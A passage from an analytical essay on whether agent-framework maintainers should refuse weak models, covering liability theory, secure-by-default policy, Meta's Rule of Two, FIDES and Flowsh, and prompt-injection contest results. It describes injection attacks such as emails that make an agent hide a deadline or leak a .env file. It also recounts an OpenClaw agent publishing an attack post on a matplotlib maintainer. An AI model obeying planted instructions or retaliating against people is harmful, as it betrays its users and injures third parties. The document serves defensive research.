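Red Hat also became a sponsor of the foundation in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*). No single company pays for everything, and the backers' interests conflict. For example, a rule that excluded small local models would benefit OpenAI and hurt NVIDIA.

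There is no sign so far that OpenAI has skewed the project's advice to benefit itself. The name checks from April would have marked GPT-6 as weak, and Anthropic's models do well in the contest results in the security documentation. OpenClaw's built-in short names, such as `opus` and `gpt`, all refer to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But users can define their own, and the documentation explains how to connect MiniMax, Z.AI and local models.

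A rule can unintentionally favour some companies. OpenClaw's April size check relied on sizes in model names, so it flagged many small local models and missed most small commercial ones. The check only gave advice, in a report that few people read, but if it had refused the models it flagged, it would have pushed users towards paid services.

Maintainers could replace the list with a published test open to any model. This would solve most of the problem, although someone would still have to choose the tasks and the pass mark. OpenClaw's maintainers have already helped write one such test, ShellBench. The conflict of interest is a serious objection to the list, but it would matter much less if outsiders ran an open test.

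### Users who do not know they are choosing

Zechner wrote pi for programmers like himself, but OpenClaw has a much wider audience. In July, the foundation counted 4.5 million new agents a week and said that many OpenClaw users had never written a line of code. Steinberger wants to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and admits this will take a lot more thought about safety.

Even programmers may not realise what they are deciding. Mihić says that most developers who run personal agents use whichever model is cheapest that week, let the framework drop to a weaker model when the main one is busy, or don't notice which model is answering. He thinks most developers don't know that each of these affects security. He offers no survey as evidence, but the claim is easy to believe because the agent keeps working after the switch.

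Defenders of user choice can answer that maintainers should inform users who know little about models rather than overrule them. Beginners can keep the recommended model, and those who change it have at least found the setting. But informing users works only if they see the information when they choose a model and then act on it. It also does little for someone who followed a guide, such as NVIDIA's, that recommended a small model. Assuming that users know what they are doing is reasonable for pi but a poor fit for a product meant for everyone.

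### People who never agreed

OpenClaw's trust model covers the operator and the operator's team, but not the people they write to, such as the bookkeeper's clients. Yet OpenClaw's *Security* notes that agents with the messaging tool can send messages across different conversations and chat services by default.

The usual reply is that any tool can harm third parties. An ordinary email program will send one client's accounts to another if a bookkeeper picks the wrong address, and nobody expects the program's developers to vet her. She is responsible for the mistake. The comparison fails when an agent sends the email without her, because she did not pick the address and may not learn of the mistake until a client complains. Privacy is a better reply, because keeping client data away from a provider also protects the clients. But that covers only some cases, and harm to third parties remains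 the weakest point in the argument for leaving everything to users.

### Defaults

Maintainers can't fully leave the choice to users, because the software needs a default for users who set nothing. When OpenClaw's setup selects GPT-6 Astra for someone with an OpenAI account, its maintainers have chosen the model. By default, they also leave the sandbox off and let commands run without approval. They call OpenClaw's defaults "conservative" and tell users who keep them that they are "in good shape". Zechner went further and made unrestricted access the only built-in option in pi. His design also limits choice, because users who want approval prompts have to add them or use another framework.

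Maintainers who don't refuse any model still influence users' choices if they set a default, which weakens any claim that they are neutral. A default can also send paying customers to a provider, so the conflict of interest exists even without a list of approved models. Maintainers could reduce the problem by setting no default and asking each new user to pick a model during setup, but the order of the options and any "recommended" label would still steer people.

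Defenders of user choice can accept all this and still distinguish a default from a refusal. The bookkeeper can change a default herself, but she would need someone else's help to get past a refusal that has no override.

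## The case for maintainers refusing weak models

The argument for refusal starts with beginners who don't know they are choosing a model and clients who never chose one, because user choice does little for either group. Maintainers know more than most users about how the tool fails, and a single change to the official version reaches everyone who installs it. Users also don't bear all the harm that weak models cause, so they have too little reason to prevent it.

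Nobody seems to have prominently called for hard enforcement of model choice in an open-source agent framework. OpenClaw's maintainers come close when they tell users not to give tools to weak models, but they leave enforcement to other protections. The case therefore has to be built from older principles in law and computer security, and from existing refusals such as Hermes Agent's minimum context window.

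### What maintainers can see

The bookkeeper sees one installation. She knows her agent filed last week's invoices correctly, but she has little evidence of how it would handle a hostile email, because she may not have received one yet. Maintainers get bug reports and security reports from many installations, and they can try the same attack on a dozen models.

Users can misjudge a model from ordinary use, because a model that completes more tasks may also make more unauthorised changes, and they would notice the finished tasks first.

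The knowledge gap between maintainers and users has probably grown with the audience. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) credits OpenClaw with opening agents to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message. Few of those people will compare attack success rates before they pick a model. A check in the official version would reach even those who never read the documentation or run the audit.

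### The cheapest cost avoider

The best-known version of this reasoning is in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for harm. Calabresi wanted to keep the total cost of accidents low, counting the harm, the precautions, the burden on people who suffer large losses and the expense of running the courts. He argued that the law should therefore place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention is worth the money.

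Under an older test, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). The court has to make that comparison itself. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* explains that Calabresi and a co-author proposed in 1972 that the court should ask only who was best placed to make the comparison and act on it. This suits agent frameworks well, because much of the work in making the comparison is finding out how likely a given model is to obey a hostile email.

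Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 ruling in which a Venice court reasoned this way. A girl had been severely injured when she fell against a glass wall in her school gym. The court found the public authorities liable, partly because they were in the best position to control the risk and invest in precautions. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, as it did after the accident, while the girl could have avoided the risk only by skipping the class. The bookkeeper's clients are in much the same position as the girl, since they can do little about the bookkeeper's agent except find another bookkeeper.

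Scholars have applied the idea to AI, though mostly to the companies that develop models. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that researchers tend to find these developers the cheapest avoiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a growing consensus on this, with a range of caveats, but does not argue the point itself. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten, who instead holds that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system.

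Framework maintainers have a better claim than the model provider to be the cheapest avoider of this particular risk, because the framework's configuration contains both the model's name and the list of tools. The provider may well be able to make a model resist hostile text at the lowest cost, since it does the training. But it can't improve the copy of a small open-weight model already on the bookkeeper's laptop, and it doesn't know whether she has connected that copy to a shell.

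### A maintainer and 10,000 users

Made-up figures help test that claim. Suppose 10,000 people run a framework with a weak model that has access to an inbox and a shell. Each has a 2% chance per year of an incident that a stronger model would have avoided, and the average loss per incident is $2,000. The expected loss is $40 per user per year, or $400,000 in total.

A user would have to spend two hours reading and testing to find out that the model is risky. At $30 an hour this costs $60, more than the $40 at stake, so skipping it makes sense. The maintainers would need 300 hours a year to test models, update the check and deal with complaints. At $100 an hour this costs $30,000, or $3 per user, far less than the $60 it would cost each user to find out alone.

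But a refusal burdens the people it stops. Suppose 7,000 users could switch to a strong enough model for $10 a year. For the other 3,000, who use the agent heavily or need to keep their data at home, switching would cost the equivalent of $200. If they could override the refusal, those 3,000 would keep the weak model and its risk.

| Policy | Finding out | Switching | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
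| Nobody acts | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Every user investigates | $600,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 | $790,000 |
| Maintainers refuse, without an override | $30,000 | $670,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Maintainers refuse, with an override | $30,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 | $220,000 |

On these figures, refusing with an override is the best policy, and refusing without one is worse than doing nothing. The result depends on who uses the override. If all 10,000 users did, the harm would return to $400,000 and the maintainers would have wasted their $30,000. A warning that persuaded the same 7,000 users to switch would work as well as a refusal. So the cheapest-avoider argument gives maintainers a good reason to do the investigating, but it supports refusal only if users ignore warnings.

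It also depends on prices. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an OpenClaw user reports spending over $400 on Claude in a week, and says a $10-a-month MiniMax subscription would cover a lot of use. Even that subscription costs $120 a year, three times the expected loss in the example. For someone who now pays nothing, switching would be worthwhile only if the average incident cost more than $6,000. A leak of client accounts could easily cost that much, but a muddled personal calendar would not.

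Harm to third parties strengthens the case for refusal. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with an unauthorised change affected someone outside the workspace. If half of the $40 loss falls on other people, a user who considers only her own losses will not spend $30 on switching models to save herself $20, even though switching would prevent $40 of harm. She can still keep the weak model if maintainers let users override the refusal.

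Calabresi was writing about who should pay after an accident, and maintainers don't normally pay for what an agent does. His reasoning shows who could take a precaution most cheaply, but it doesn't give an unpaid maintainer a financial reason to take it.

### Secure by design and secure by default

Governments have made a similar argument about ordinary software. In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries. It asks software manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws, and make senior managers responsible for security.

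"Secure by design" means that a manufacturer deals with likely attacks while planning and building a product. "Secure by default" means that the product resists common attacks as soon as a customer installs it, without extra charges or complicated settings. Customers should understand that relaxing a protection raises the risk.

The agencies also criticise hardening guides, which list the settings customers must change to make a product safe. They would prefer manufacturers to make the safe settings the default and publish a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each one. OpenClaw's advice on small models is a hardening guide, because the user has to add the sandbox and the tool limits by hand. If the maintainers followed the agencies' approach, a small model with access to an inbox would not start until the user had either added those protections or changed a setting whose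 documentation explained the risk.

This guidance is the best support for refusal in existing policy, and it favours a refusal with an override. But it does not discuss model choice, and a framework could also follow it by turning on the sandbox for everyone, whatever their model.

The guidance also addresses manufacturers with customers, which many open-source projects are not. The White House's March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy says that responsibility should rest with those most able to prevent harm, but not with the open-source developer of a component that a company builds into a commercial product. That exclusion would fit the maintainer of a small library for reading calendar files, but it fits OpenClaw poorly because people install OpenClaw directly and use it as a finished product.

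### Whether maintainers are to blame

Someone who can easily prevent a harm is not automatically responsible for it. People usually also consider whether that person could foresee the harm, how much control they had over it and whether they benefited from the activity that caused it.

OpenClaw's maintainers foresee the harm, since their own documentation warns about it. They can guard against it without knowing which user will lose which files, just as a carmaker installs brakes without knowing which driver will need them. Publishing a warning shows that they took the danger seriously and makes it harder for them to say later that they had no reason to act.

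Maintainers control only part of an agent system. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, describes the "harness", the ordinary code around a model, as the part that determines how and for what purposes people can use it. Maintainers write that code, but they don't control the user's computer, the model's training or the emails that strangers send, and anyone can change their code after downloading it.

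Developers often use this division of work to explain why a problem belongs to someone else. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer, and left them to whoever worked on the system before or after them. An agent framework makes this easy because the maintainers can say the model provider or the user is responsible, the provider can say the maintainers are, and the user may not know there was anything to decide.

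Open-source developers have further reasons for declining responsibility. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed members of a project that develops software for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The software designer Coraline Ada Ehmke sums up their justifications as four arguments: freedom 0, openness, the idea that technology is "just a hammer", and inevitability. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), Widder notes that most deepfakes online are pornography made without the consent of the women in them.

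A check on model choice can protect people who would otherwise run a weak model by accident, even though others will run one whatever the maintainers do. That second group is a better argument against refusing weak models than the claim that maintainers, like hammer makers, aren't responsible for how people use their tools. The hammer comparison is weak because an outsider can try to redirect an agent by emailing it instructions.

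Widder and colleagues also distinguish harm that comes from how developers build a system from harm that comes from how people use it, with many cases in between. Open-source projects are good at finding the first kind, because anyone can inspect the code, but they have few ways to deal with the second. A weak model that forwards a client folder falls between the two, because the bookkeeper chose the model and the software accepted it without a warning.

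This makes refusal easier to justify here than in the deepfake project. A restriction there would frustrate someone trying to make abusive videos. The bookkeeper does not want her clients' accounts sent to a criminal, so a check that prevents it would help her do what she was trying to do.

### What unpaid volunteers owe

Someone who benefits from a risky activity has more reason to pay to make it safer. In Calabresi's scheme, a manufacturer that has to pay for accidents can spread the cost by raising its prices, which in the example would mean $3 per user. A free framework has no price to raise, so its maintainers would do $30,000 worth of work that mostly benefits other people. Volunteers required to maintain a list of acceptable models might stop publishing the software instead.

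It seems reasonable to expect more from a project as its resources and audience grow. A programmer who shares a weekend experiment should describe it honestly and warn people about dangers they might miss. OpenClaw has a foundation, corporate sponsors and full-time maintainers, so it has the resources to test models. It also invites people who have never written code to use it, and they are the least able to test models themselves.

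Maintainers may also have more freedom to act than other developers. *It's About Power* (Widder et al., 2023) found that even relatively powerful software engineers often lacked the power to resolve their ethical concerns, because of their employers' incentives or their insecure position. An open-source maintainer can usually add a check without a manager's permission. Maintainers have less of that freedom when sponsors pay for the work, especially if some sponsors sell the models the check would favour.

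### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who had no part in running it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. He had turned down a small speed improvement from the agent's account, crabby-rathbun, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in each contribution, and Shambaugh had prepared this task to help new programmers learn. The agent replied with a link to a blog post about him (Willison, 2026). The 1,100-word post accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

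The user behind the agent later came forward anonymously. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the agent ran on OpenClaw in a sandbox, with its own accounts. The user had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and answer comments without asking. The user denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the user had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had posed as an AI.

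The post did some damage. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotes that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site retracted its article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh pointed out at the time that there was nobody he could identify and hold to account for the original post.

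Nobody has established which model wrote the post, so it is impossible to say whether a minimum model requirement would have blocked that model. The user did not name the models, and switched between several from different providers so that no single company would see everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the system as "Unknown large language model".

There are reasons to doubt that it would have. The agent found a programming task, wrote code for it, researched its critic and published a persuasive essay, so the model was probably fairly capable. The main cause may have been the agent's personality file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to "stand down", although the agent may have written some of the file itself. A test of whether a model resists strangers' instructions would not show how it responds to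 a file like this. Shambaugh says the website versions of ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a post, but a model can behave differently when a framework gives it other instructions.

An override would hardly have stopped this user either, since anyone who could set up that system could change a setting. The sandbox protected the user's personal data but not Shambaugh. A rule requiring a person to approve each public post would have had a better chance of protecting him, because the user says they didn't read this one before the agent published it.

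The case does support the claim that maintainers are well placed to act. The user had set up the agent so that no model provider could see everything it did, but every model ran through the same framework. However, Shambaugh did not ask for a minimum model. He called for ways to identify agents and trace their owners, liability for the people who run them, and a duty for online platforms to enforce these rules.

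### Users who leave for unsafe copies

A refusal could lead people like the bookkeeper's nephew to use a stranger's modified copy of the framework. An override removes most of the reason to do this, because changing a setting is easier than replacing the program.

In the earlier example, refusing weak models but allowing an override saved $180,000 compared with doing nothing. If an unsafe copy triples the expected loss from $40 to $120, each person who switches to one instead of paying $10 for a stronger model adds $110 to the total cost. The saving would disappear if about 1,640 of the 7,000 people switched. It seems unlikely that almost a quarter of them would install a stranger's copy to avoid changing one setting, although a confusing error message would raise the number. When Hermes refused tinfoil-hat's model, its message did not explain how to fix the real problem.

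More users might switch to a competing framework with no such check, which is easier than finding a modified copy and looks more respectable. A single project can't prevent this, and if it loses users to rivals, its maintainers will be tempted to drop the rule. Maintainers of several frameworks could reduce the problem by agreeing on a common test.

### Appearing to guarantee the rest

If a framework refuses some models, users may wrongly assume the others are safe. In the *ClawSafety* tests, 45% of the email attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which OpenClaw's name checks from April would have accepted. A user who trusts the check might connect an agent to a bank account she would otherwise have kept away from it.

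Defenders of refusal can answer that maintainers already endorse models whenever they recommend one or set a default. Maintainers can also give a specific reason for a refusal, such as "This model failed our test for hostile emails," without labeling every other model "approved," which would invite false confidence. This does not settle whether such a check adds to the maintainers' legal duties.

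Users whose models are accepted never see the refusal message, however carefully it is worded. Maintainers who refuse weak models would therefore still need to restrict what accepted models can do and tell users why.

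## The case for limiting what a weak model may do

If maintainers have to restrict even the models they accept, they could accept any model and rely on the restrictions. Under this compromise, an agent's permissions would depend on how strong its model is or on what the agent has read. Someone with a small local model could still use the framework, but without some of its functions. OpenClaw's advice on small models and Claude Code's auto mode both tie permissions to the model. Several newer defences instead restrict the agent according to the data it handles, whichever model it uses.

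### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a simple limit. In any one session, an agent that works without supervision may have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that could come from an attacker.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties must have a person approve its actions, or pass some other reliable check. Meta wants developers to follow the rule until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta", developer Simon Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting a file.

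The bookkeeper's assistant has all three properties. A hostile email can reach it, it can open the client folder, and it can send mail. The attack needs each of these, so removing any one of them stops it. Meta works through the options for an imaginary Email-Bot, and for the bookkeeper they would look like this:

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What she would lose |
|---|---|---|
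| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from senders she trusts | Invoices from new suppliers, until she adds them |
| Private access | It works in a separate mailbox with nothing sensitive in it | Any task that needs the client folder |
| Outward action | It reads everything, but sends mail only to approved people or after she has checked the draft | Replies to anyone else while she is asleep |

The first option fails if the hostile email comes from a sender she trusts, as in the *ClawSafety* tests. The third option probably suits her best, but read strictly, it would also require her to approve the filing each morning, because moving an attachment changes something on her laptop.

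An agent can also switch between options partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently disables outside communication before it opens anything internal.

A framework could enforce much of this rule, because its configuration lists the agent's tools. Maintainers would mark the email reader as a source of both untrusted input and private data, and the sending tool as a means of outward action. The framework would then require approval whenever an agent had both tools. This check would not depend on the model, so a misleading model name could not defeat it.

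But the rule would restrict GPT-6 Astra as much as a 4-billion-parameter model. Maintainers could exempt strong models, but Meta's reasoning offers little support for that, because Meta treats prompt injection as an unsolved weakness in every language model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests narrowing the rule to riskier uses instead.

### FIDES and labelled data

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session even if every email in it turns out to be harmless. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system whose labels record whether each piece of data is trusted and who may read it.

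When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label on each count. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every input may read the result. Suppose one file is for the bookkeeper and her client Lee, and another is for the bookkeeper and her client Chen. The readers of a summary of both files are:

{bookkeeper, Lee} ∩ {bookkeeper, Chen} = {bookkeeper}

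FIDES applies two main rules to these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if everything that led to the request was trusted. It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can require either rule or both for a given tool. Ordinary code checks the rules, so the result does not depend on whether the model recognises an attack.

Microsoft includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Its documentation gives the example of an agent that sorts problem reports for a public software project. An attacker files a report that ends with an instruction to open `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post the contents as a public comment. The attack would go as follows:

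1. The agent reads the report, and the framework labels the session untrusted.
2. The model obeys the instruction and opens `.env`. The framework allows this but now labels the session private as well.
3. The model requests the public comment. The framework refuses, because the comment tool accepts only public data.

If the attacker had asked the agent to change a file instead, the framework would have refused that too, because the file-writing tool does not accept requests from an untrusted session. In both cases the attacker gets nothing, even though the attack fully manipulates the model. Developers can also have the framework ask the user for approval instead of refusing.

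By default, Microsoft's version also keeps untrusted text away from the main model. The main model receives only a reference to the text, while a second model with no tools reads it and answers questions about it. OpenClaw's maintainers suggest a similar split between two agents, but FIDES also labels the second model's answer as untrusted, so the main model cannot use it to get around the rules. Costa and colleagues also restrict some answers to yes or no. If the question is whether an email asks for a meeting, an attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot use it to pass a new instruction to the main model. A longer answer gives an attacker more opportunity to manipulate its content, and a hostile email could still cause the second model to return an empty summary.

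### The cost in lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that researchers can combine with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no rules, and none succeeded with the rules on. But the rules also blocked legitimate work. Without any attack, they cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. FIDES completed more tasks, 52.5% and 47.6% respectively, because it hides untrusted text from the main model.

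Many of the banking failures were intentional. The tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Paying an invoice that arrived by email is the same kind of task, so the bookkeeper would often run into this problem.

GPT-4o caused other failures, for example by mixing up the references to hidden text. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model, and 41% with GPT-4o. This is a problem for the middle view, because the limits are most necessary for weak models, which probably perform worst under them.

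The drop in task completion also depends on which rules are used. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 83.7% of AgentDojo's tasks with only AgentDojo's built-in defence, 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from, and 33.2% under FIDES's rules. In *SPA* (2026), adding information-flow rules cut an agent's task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% for little benefit, since the attack success rate was only 0.4% to begin with. Better design can recover some of the lost task completion, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a limit to how much it can recover on its own.

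These losses look smaller when the comparison includes human approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many real agents already ask a person before every consequential action. With o3-mini, such an agent completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without needing approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, the researchers' own design.

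Prudentia takes the rules into account when it plans, and it can ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a supplier's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. This saves time, but a user who vouches for a hostile email has approved everything in it.

The most recent test, *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), used a current model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It extended the labels to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records the files the command opens and the sites it contacts. It holds back file changes until it has checked the labels, and it checks network requests before they leave because they cannot be recalled afterwards.

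The researchers compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes. The lax one allowed everything. The standard one, based on Claude Code's settings, protected important configuration files and limited network access to commonly used sites. The strict one made all files read-only and let commands reach only sites that distribute software packages. With nobody available to approve anything, the results were:

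| Protection | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Almost all of Flowsh's losses were on office tasks that combined untrusted and private data, as the bookkeeper's does. It completed 6 of 27 runs of those tasks, compared with all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data.

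With a person to approve exceptions, that figure rose to 21 of 27, and Flowsh completed 88.2% of office tasks overall. It required 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the lax sandbox when every action it could not guarantee to be safe needed approval. But Kim and colleagues simulated an approver who rejected every attack and accepted everything else, whereas real users will make mistakes. Flowsh also made completed tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

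Wherever the researchers name the model that had these losses, it is a commercial model running on a provider's servers. A 9-billion-parameter model on a home computer would probably lose more.

### Making OpenClaw's advice automatic

OpenClaw has a setting, `tools.byProvider`, that removes tools when a particular provider or model is in use. Users currently have to set it themselves, but the maintainers could set defaults for weak models, so that their advice takes effect unless the user changes it.

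The framework would check the model whenever a session started, the user switched models or a fallback model took over. If the model was weak, the framework would turn on the sandbox, switch off the web tools and leave only tools that read files. It would then show the user what it had removed and which setting would restore it.

Users can easily get these settings wrong. In OpenClaw, blocking the `write` tool does not block `apply_patch`, a separate tool that also changes files. To stop an agent from editing anything, a user has to block the whole group of tools. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found OpenClaw's permissions hard to understand in general, because they apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which level overrides the others. If the maintainers wrote and tested the limits for weak models once, users would not have to work this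 out.

An automatic version would also need to cover email, which OpenClaw's audit left out of its check on small models. Under the Rule of Two, a weak model that reads the bookkeeper's inbox should not send mail without her approval.

Under these limits, the bookkeeper's small model could still read the overnight invoices and tell her what was in them, but it could not file them or look up a supplier's address on the web. She might reasonably question whether the agent was still worth having. Someone like tinfoil-hat, who was happy with a 9-billion-parameter model's web searches, would lose them. Everyone with a weak model would also lose shell commands.

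The strict sandbox in Kim and colleagues' test is the closest measured equivalent to such limits. Even with a strong model, it allowed fewer than half of the office tasks and almost none of the command-line tasks. For many people, limits this tight would amount to a refusal.

Fallback models would cause another problem. If the main model failed overnight and a weak one took over, the agent would lose half its tools mid-job. Pausing the job until the main model returned would probably be better.

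Nous Research could similarly make Hermes Agent run weak models' commands in a sandbox without network access by default. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration*, commands run directly on the user's machine by default, with no isolation. Hermes can instead run them in a sandbox created with Docker, and the setting `docker_network: false` cuts that sandbox off from the network.

Maintainers could also impose a sandbox on everyone. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with a network policy. It also forces at least one security setting on every OpenClaw process, and that setting stops the agent from looking up the host's credentials on Amazon's cloud. This approach has the big advantage that nobody has to decide which models are weak, but it also restricts people who use strong models.

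### Firms that decide for their staff

In a firm, the person who installs an agent is often not the person who uses it, and an administrator can set limits that staff cannot change. The administrator knows what data the firm holds, which the maintainers do not, and can test a model on the firm's work before allowing it.

Nous Research's *Managed Scope* explains that a Hermes administrator can fix particular settings, such as the model provider, for every user of a machine. The fixed values override the user's configuration file and anything set in the command shell, while users still control all other settings. A firm could therefore require Docker and let staff choose the model, or do the reverse. The lock works only on standard accounts, so staff with administrator rights on their laptops can get around it.

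In Claude Code, an administrator can list the permitted models under `availableModels`. According to Anthropic's documentation from when Opus 4.6 was current, this list stopped staff from switching to other models but did not affect the "Default" option, which depended on the account type. Even an empty list left the default model available. To restrict that too, an administrator also had to set the `model` option, which replaced the default. The list also had to be in the firm's managed settings, because Claude Code merged lists from the user's and project's settings.

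OpenClaw's `modelPolicy.allow` does a similar job, but the framework is less suited to firms whose staff do not all trust each other. In May 2026, OpenClaw advised users in that position to run separate installations with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines.

Administrator controls largely settle the question for firms. Maintainers build the controls, and someone who knows the work and has authority over the staff decides how to use them. The controls don't help the bookkeeper, who works alone and is her own administrator.

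### Whether limits make a minimum model unnecessary

If tool limits stop every attack whatever the model does, a minimum model requirement adds nothing against prompt injection. Kim and colleagues come close to showing that tool limits can do this. In their tests, the attacker controlled all of the model's output once hostile text reached it. No real model could do worse, and Flowsh still blocked all 40 attacks.

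The result depends on correct labels and well-chosen rules. All three attacks that beat the standard sandbox did so by writing to a code editor's settings file. Kolluri and colleagues also exclude some attacks, such as hostile instructions hidden in a tool's description, because their system treats tool descriptions as trusted.

Users may also switch the limits off. The limits interfere most with tasks that combine strangers' messages with private data, which are a large part of what people want an email assistant for. If the bookkeeper's agent keeps failing to file invoices and one setting fixes it, she will probably change the setting, leaving her with a weak model and no limits. Maintainers can reduce this risk by letting her approve a single blocked action, as Microsoft's version does, so the invoice gets filed and the other protections stay on. Microsoft also offers a trial mode that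 blocks nothing and shows developers how the labels would apply, so they can fix overly strict rules before enforcing them.

Defenders of a minimum model requirement can reply that model choice and tool limits guard against different failures. Meta says its rule does not prevent agents' own mistakes, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels cannot rule out hallucinations or misread instructions.

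Suppose the bookkeeper with two clients named Lee asks her agent to send one of them his accounts, and it picks the wrong Lee. Under the rules in Kim and colleagues' tests, the message would go out, because a request based only on trusted data may send private data to anyone. The researchers suggest a stricter setting that would check the list of readers every time. This would catch the mistake if the file's label were right, but it would require more approvals. No label would prevent an agent from entering the wrong amount in a ledger it was allowed to edit.

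Limits reduce the harm an agent's mistakes can cause. An agent that cannot send mail cannot send it to the wrong person, and one that works on a copy of the ledger cannot ruin the original. But an agent can still do harm with the permissions it needs for its job, and the main protection against that is a more careful model.

This is a good reason to choose a careful model, but a weaker reason to require a large or recent one. Qwen 3.5 Plus made the most unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, but its name contains no parameter count, so OpenClaw's April size check would have skipped it.

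## Whether a model's name, size or version predicts its safety

A minimum model requirement helps only if maintainers can tell safer models from less safe ones. OpenClaw's audit from April 2026 assessed models by name, version number and parameter count, which a framework can read before the agent starts. Researchers have attacked dozens of models and counted how often the attacks succeeded against each one, so their results can be used to check such rules.

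### The Gray Swan competition

One of the larger tests is the public contest that OpenClaw's maintainers cite. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

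Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through a conversation. In one, a user has asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has written one of the emails in the inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply hid this from the user.

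The success rate was 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% with Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% with Haiku 4.5, 4.8% with Kimi K2 and 8.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13, not counting four scenarios from a pilot round.

Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable (r = -0.31), with capability accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation between models. This link may be a coincidence, since a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 30% of the time if capability made no difference (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general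 ability.

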